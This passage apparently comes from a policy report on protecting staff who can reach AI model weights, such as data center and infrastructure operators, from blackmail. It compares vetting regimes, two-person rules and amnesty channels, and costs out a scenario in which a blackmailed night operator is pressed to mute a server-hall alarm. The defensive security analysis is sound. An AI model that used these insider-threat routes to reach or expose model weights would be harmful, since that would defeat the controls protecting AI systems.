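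The company could begin by protecting the people a blackmailer would most want to reach. If 60 of 3,000 employees are custodians, disconnecting their mailboxes, chats and calendars from general-purpose agents would affect 2% of the staff. Custodians could still use an AI assistant that receives filtered messages and forgets each task when it ends. Some would lose time, and senior executives might be the first to ask for an exemption. Custodians' human assistants and close colleagues would need the same protection, because they have copies of many of the same messages.

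## What transfers to operators of critical infrastructure

AI developers rent much of their computing power from data centers, which depend on power plants, grids and telecom networks. Someone who works at any of these, rather than at an AI company, can shut down a model or give an outsider access to it. The law already requires nuclear plants and some grid companies to vet such people, but many companies that house AI systems face much lighter rules.

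### Four existing regimes

| Regime | What it checks | How often | What staff must report about themselves | Are two people required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Identity, past jobs, credit, references, criminal record, psychology | Criminal record and credit every 5 years, or 3 for sensitive jobs | Arrests, charges and court cases | For a few tasks, and in vital areas after a credible threat |
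| US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program | Top-level clearance, health, psychology, drugs, alcohol, conduct at work | Every year | Medical treatment and anything that could affect their reliability | Under other department rules |
| North American grid standard CIP-004 | Identity, seven-year criminal record | Every 7 years | Nothing | No |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Identity, criminal record relevant to the job | No set interval | Nothing | No |

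The nuclear plant rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online regulations) as *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, applies to people on site, anyone who could harm the plant's safety electronically from elsewhere, and those who do the vetting. A person refused at one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, without passing a full new check. Applicants can see and correct the information about them, and anyone refused can ask for an impartial review by the plant's management.

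Employees must promptly report any arrest or serious court case, and an official must reconsider their access the same day. They must also pass an exam on recognizing worrying behavior in colleagues, and report it when they see it. The federal list of what employees must report about themselves does not include affairs, debts or blackmail demands, though a plant can add them.

The Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with large amounts of weapons-grade material. Under the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, they must report any behavior or condition that could affect their work, including recurring money trouble and unusual stress. The list ends with "any circumstances which tend to show that the individual is not reliable", which could well include a blackmail demand.

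A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take them off sensitive work immediately, but removal alone is not a reason to cut their pay or benefits. The program also keeps psychological records separate from other medical files. Both protections make it safer for employees to be honest. But officials must resolve any doubt about certification against the employee, which gives people a reason to say as little as possible.

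Before vetting anyone, operators of critical infrastructure could also check whether tighter controls would make the vetting unnecessary. A manager who wants to add a job to the program must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would remove the need, and use them if practicable. For example, a data center that prevented night staff from muting alarms alone would have less need to question them about their private lives.

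The grid standard requires much less. Coggno's *NERC CIP Cybersecurity Training for Electric Utilities and Grid Operators* lists its main requirements as quarterly security reminders, training at least every 15 months, an identity check and a criminal records check. Utilities must also cancel a person's access within 24 hours of dismissal and confirm every quarter who has access, according to The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-2*. These rules are useful against angry former employees, but they would not uncover an affair or a gambling debt. Grid standards revised mainly to accommodate virtual machines take effect on April 1, 2028 (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026)).

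The 2022 EU directive lets operators of critical infrastructure ask the authorities to run background checks on people in sensitive roles, including those with remote access, if the operator can justify the request. But its article on background checks doesn't apply to banks, telecoms, cloud providers or data centers, which come under separate EU laws. A 2024 regulation requires cloud and data center companies to verify staff backgrounds where the role calls for it, but only "to the extent feasible".

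### How well the regimes work

Nobody appears to publish how many people US nuclear plants refuse or remove, or how many employees report themselves. The plants share refusals with one another but not with the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does publish drug and alcohol results, and fewer than 1% of tests are positive in a typical year. Those results are weak evidence about employees' private secrets. In the best-known failure, Sharif Mobley, described earlier, passed the checks at several plants.

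The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would end the repeat credit checks on the grounds that experience has shown they "add little value". The Commission believes that criminal record updates and observation by colleagues reveal problems more effectively, but it doesn't say how many problems either method has found. Debt is a common source of pressure, and someone who is ashamed of it may behave normally at work. Without the repeat checks, plants would depend more on people disclosing their debts voluntarily, which the rule doesn't require.

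The proposal would also drop the annual review by a supervisor who already sees the employee often. This seems a small loss, since the supervisor has probably already formed an opinion of the employee. It would also have contractors' vetting services audited every 24 months instead of every 12, which is more worrying because, as the Commission notes, plants can't easily observe what contractors do. The final rule is due on January 11, 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

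There seem to be no regular public figures on the Human Reliability Program either. The Energy Department publishes decisions on individual appeals, but these cover only people who contested a removal. In 2010 its inspector general reported 16 alcohol-related incidents over three years among about 600 staff of the office that transports nuclear weapons. The office's agents must be certified under the program. The incidents show that certified people still get into compromising situations, but not how many more there would have been without annual checks. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had not fully carried out its wider insider threat program, which dates from 2014.

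The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended the program after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim is still open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

Grid companies face regular audits and sometimes large fines. In 2019 regulators approved a $10 million penalty against a group of utilities, which news organizations identified as Duke Energy, for 127 violations of the grid security standards. Some concerned who had access to sensitive systems. Coggno, which sells compliance training, says that audit findings under CIP-004 come from missing paperwork. An audit can therefore confirm that a company ran a criminal records check without showing that the check would have stopped anyone.

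It is too early to evaluate the EU directive. In November 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for not fully adopting it on time, and member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical operators.

### Cloud and outsourced administrators

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access to the systems, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered the commands for them. Many escorts had little programming experience, and some earned not much more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts couldn't really tell whether the commands were harmful.

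This looked like a two-person rule but lacked its most important feature, which is that both people can judge the work. Only the engineers could judge it, and a foreign government could have put pressure on them or their families without knowing a secret about them. The escorts had passed the government's vetting, but the foreign government could have ignored them because they would probably have typed in a harmful command without recognizing it.

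Microsoft said its practices met the government's requirements, but it stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the report. The Defense Department ordered an outside audit, and Congress later barred people in China and several other countries from such work. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers did harm. The ban deals with a foreign state's power over people on its own territory, but an escort who doesn't understand the commands is just as weak a check on a blackmailed engineer in the United States.

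A cloud company can make an escort more useful by letting remote engineers run only scripts that a qualified colleague has reviewed. The escort then only has to confirm that the script matches the approved one, which takes much less skill. Unusual repairs that need new commands require an escort who is an engineer. That costs more, but such repairs should be a minority of the work.

Support staff at outside firms can be just as valuable to an attacker. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data, then demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Between 2012 and 2017 Muhammad Fahd paid AT&T call center employees to unlock phones and install malicious software on the company's network. Each bribe also gave the briber a secret to use later against the employee who took it.

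Operators often don't know who the people controlling their systems really are. An Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 had helped North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at more than 300 US companies. Confidential interviews and amnesties don't help with someone who is using a false identity, so the identity check has to come first.

Nuclear rules require plants to reserve the right to audit their contractors and subcontractors at any time, including without notice. A data center could require the same in its contracts, along with a list of every person who can log in. It should also give those people access to its amnesty channel. A data center can promise not to sue a subcontractor's employee, but it can't stop the subcontractor from firing them. The contract could require the subcontractor to keep paying anyone it removes from sensitive work after an honest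 report, as the Energy Department's program encourages. Subcontractors will charge for that promise, so it makes sense to limit it to the few people with administrator access.

Operators could find those few by applying a test from an NRC rule, reproduced by FindLaw, for facilities that handle nuclear material. The rule requires these facilities to identify every job in which a person could steal material or commit sabotage alone, or "by directing or coercing any individual to assist". That also covers managers who have no technical access but can give orders to someone who does.

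### Small utilities

CIP-004, including its personnel checks, applies only to the more important grid systems. It doesn't cover those the standards call low-impact, which smaller utilities often run. In September 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission raised the possibility of a study on how attackers could exploit low-impact systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). An attack on one small system may do little damage, but a blackmailer who controlled an administrator at a firm serving 50 of them could do much more.

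Many US water utilities have no federal vetting rules for their staff. In 2019 a former employee of a rural water district in Kansas logged in remotely and shut down part of the process for disinfecting drinking water. He had left about two months earlier, and his job had included monitoring the plant from home after hours. The utility had apparently never changed the shared passcode. CIP-004 would have required a large grid company to cancel his access within 24 hours, and doing so would have cost the utility almost nothing.

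A utility with a dozen employees can't offer much confidentiality, because the person who hears a disclosure may be the employee's relative or friend. A state association could run a reporting line for many utilities. Two-person rules are also hard to follow with so few employees, but neighboring utilities could approve each other's most dangerous changes remotely. Each would then have to trust the other with some knowledge of its systems, which lawyers and insurers may dislike.

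### Nights and emergencies

Data centers often have very few people on duty at night. In August 2023, a voltage dip knocked out cooling units at a Microsoft data center near Sydney. Microsoft concluded that the night team of three was too small to restart them in time across such a large site, and temporarily increased it to seven. Requiring two people for every sensitive action would have tied up two of those three and made the outage worse.

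Each nuclear plant has two alarm stations, staffed around the clock. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, an operator in one station can't deactivate a lock on a protected area, or change the status of an alarm sensor, without the agreement of the operator in the other. This arrangement could work well in data centers, because the second operator could be in another building or city.

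Staff can also break minimum staffing rules without noticing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a plant where both reactor operators on shift left the control room while the reactor was running. A senior operator remained with three trainees, one of whom eventually noticed that nobody qualified was supervising him. Software that blocks a command until a second person approves it doesn't depend on staff remembering the rule.

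Emergencies need an exception, and the NRC's is fairly strict. Plant staff may depart from their license conditions when public safety urgently requires it, but a licensed senior operator must approve first. This works because a senior operator has to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. When a data center has only one person on duty, nobody else is there to approve an exception, so managers have to decide in advance what that person may do alone.

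Anyone should be able to take an action that reduces immediate danger, such as cutting the power to burning equipment, unlocking an exit or letting firefighters in, without waiting for approval. Actions that disable a safeguard, such as muting an alarm or turning off a camera, can usually wait two minutes for a phone call. When an action is both urgent and dangerous, such as unlocking every door during a fire, the system can allow it immediately and automatically send a guard to the scene.

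### Unions and works councils

Operators of critical infrastructure are more likely than AI companies to have unionized employees, and unions can limit what an employer asks. An earlier version of the grid standard, NERC's *CIP-004-4*, made background checks subject to existing union agreements. In Germany, works councils have a say over staff questionnaires and over technology that can monitor employees. A company that wants to ask employees about debts or record what they do on screen generally has to negotiate first.

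Negotiation takes time, but it can make self-disclosure safer. A union contract is a good place for an enforceable promise that nobody will lose pay for reporting a blackmail demand. Unions can also negotiate a more independent appeal for workers who lose access. In 2012 a US appeals court held that Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules did not prevent an outside arbitrator from reviewing a nuclear worker's loss of access. Plant owners had argued that an arbitrator might restore an unreliable person's access. That risk is real, but employees have more reason to answer honestly if they can appeal to someone outside the company.

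Union representatives can also help in a crisis. A frightened employee may trust a union representative more than a security manager, and unionized workers in the United States can generally ask for one at an interview that could lead to discipline. The representative would then know the employee's secret, so the union needs its own confidentiality rules.

### AI agents in control rooms and on support desks

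Control rooms have mostly used AI as an assistant. Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, began using generative AI in 2024 to search its technical documents. In 2025, the state's grid operator announced a pilot of software that reads reports about equipment outages. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and several allies advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions in industrial systems.

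An assistant that only searches manuals is unlikely to be exposed to secrets, and operators should try to keep its access that narrow. Shift logs and scheduling messages are a greater risk, because people use them to explain absences. Vetting files, such as the Human Reliability Program's reviews, are riskier still and belong in a separate personnel store like the one suggested earlier.

AI agents gain power when they work on support desks, because resetting a password can give someone control of an account. Human agents already give that control to the wrong people. In 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued its contractor Cognizant, claiming that help-desk staff had reset passwords for a hacker who phoned and asked, and that this led to about $380 million in damage. Cognizant blamed Clorox's own security. A blackmailed employee could ask an AI agent to reset a colleague's password, then use the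 colleague's account to give the second approval for an action. An agent should therefore never be able to reset an administrator's credentials by itself.

As in code review, an AI agent should be able to refuse requests but not approve them, even if managers are tempted to use it as the second person on the night shift.

### A lone night operator

Suppose a company runs ten data centers in one region, with one operator in each building at night. At 2 a.m. one of the operators gets a message from someone who knows about his gambling debts and has copies of the loan papers. The sender threatens to show the papers to his wife and employer unless he mutes the alarm on a server hall door by 3 a.m. The servers in that hall store an AI developer's model weights.

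In the report's first worked example, refusing had an expected loss of 60, complying 50, and reporting 30 plus any sanction. If the blackmailer's deadline passes before the security office opens at 8 a.m., the operator can only refuse or comply, and complying has the lower expected loss. A generous amnesty for reporting helps him only if he can reach someone at night.

The costs below are invented but roughly realistic. Covering one night post all week takes about 2.5 people, so the company has 25 night operators, and each costs it $100,000 a year.

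| Practice | What it changes for the operator | Cost for all ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-disclosure | Refusing falls to 30 and complying to 40 | $9,000 a year for confidential interviews |
| A second person in each building | Complying rises to 90, because a colleague may notice | $2.5 million a year |
| One remote approver for all ten buildings | Complying rises to 90, if the approver checks properly | $250,000 a year |
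| A reporting line open all night, with a sanction of 10 | Reporting becomes possible and has an expected loss of 40 | $73,000 a year for an on-call manager and a relief operator |
| Less personal data for AI agents | The blackmailer may never learn of the debts | $8,000 once, to change permissions |

Self-disclosure takes few resources, but it works only if the operator mentioned his debts months before the blackmailer approached him. Limiting the agents' data helps only if the blackmailer found the debts through the company, perhaps in a message asking to swap shifts because of a court date, and not if a lender sold the loan papers.

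Staff who handle reports of blackmail must be able to call in a relief operator as well as reach the manager. Without a replacement, the manager would be tempted to leave a frightened operator in charge of the alarms until morning instead of sending him home on full pay.

The remote approver gives the best protection for the money. If operators at each of ten buildings ask to mute an alarm three times a week at night, and each request takes ten minutes, the approver spends five hours a week on them. Ten minutes is enough time to look at the camera, check for a work order and call the operator. A blackmailed operator would probably say that the sensor was faulty, which the approver can't easily disprove. The approver could allow the alarm to be muted but send a guard to stand at the door until a technician repairs the sensor, which protects the servers whether or not the operator is telling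 the truth.

If a blackmailer turns to violence, a duress code would help. Many burglar alarms have one, which appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. The company should tell its operators when to use the code, because intruders who discover that the alarm is still working may blame the person they threatened.

An approver in another building needs a working network. If the company lets operators act alone whenever the connection fails, an attacker can cut the cable first. If it forbids all changes, a real fault could leave an alarm that nobody can silence. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator mute one alarm for 15 minutes while the system alerts a guard over a separate cellular link.

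A company with only one data center would have to pay the full $250,000 for its own approver. It could instead hire a monitoring firm that serves many sites, but the firm's staff would need the same vetting, training and amnesty as the night operator.
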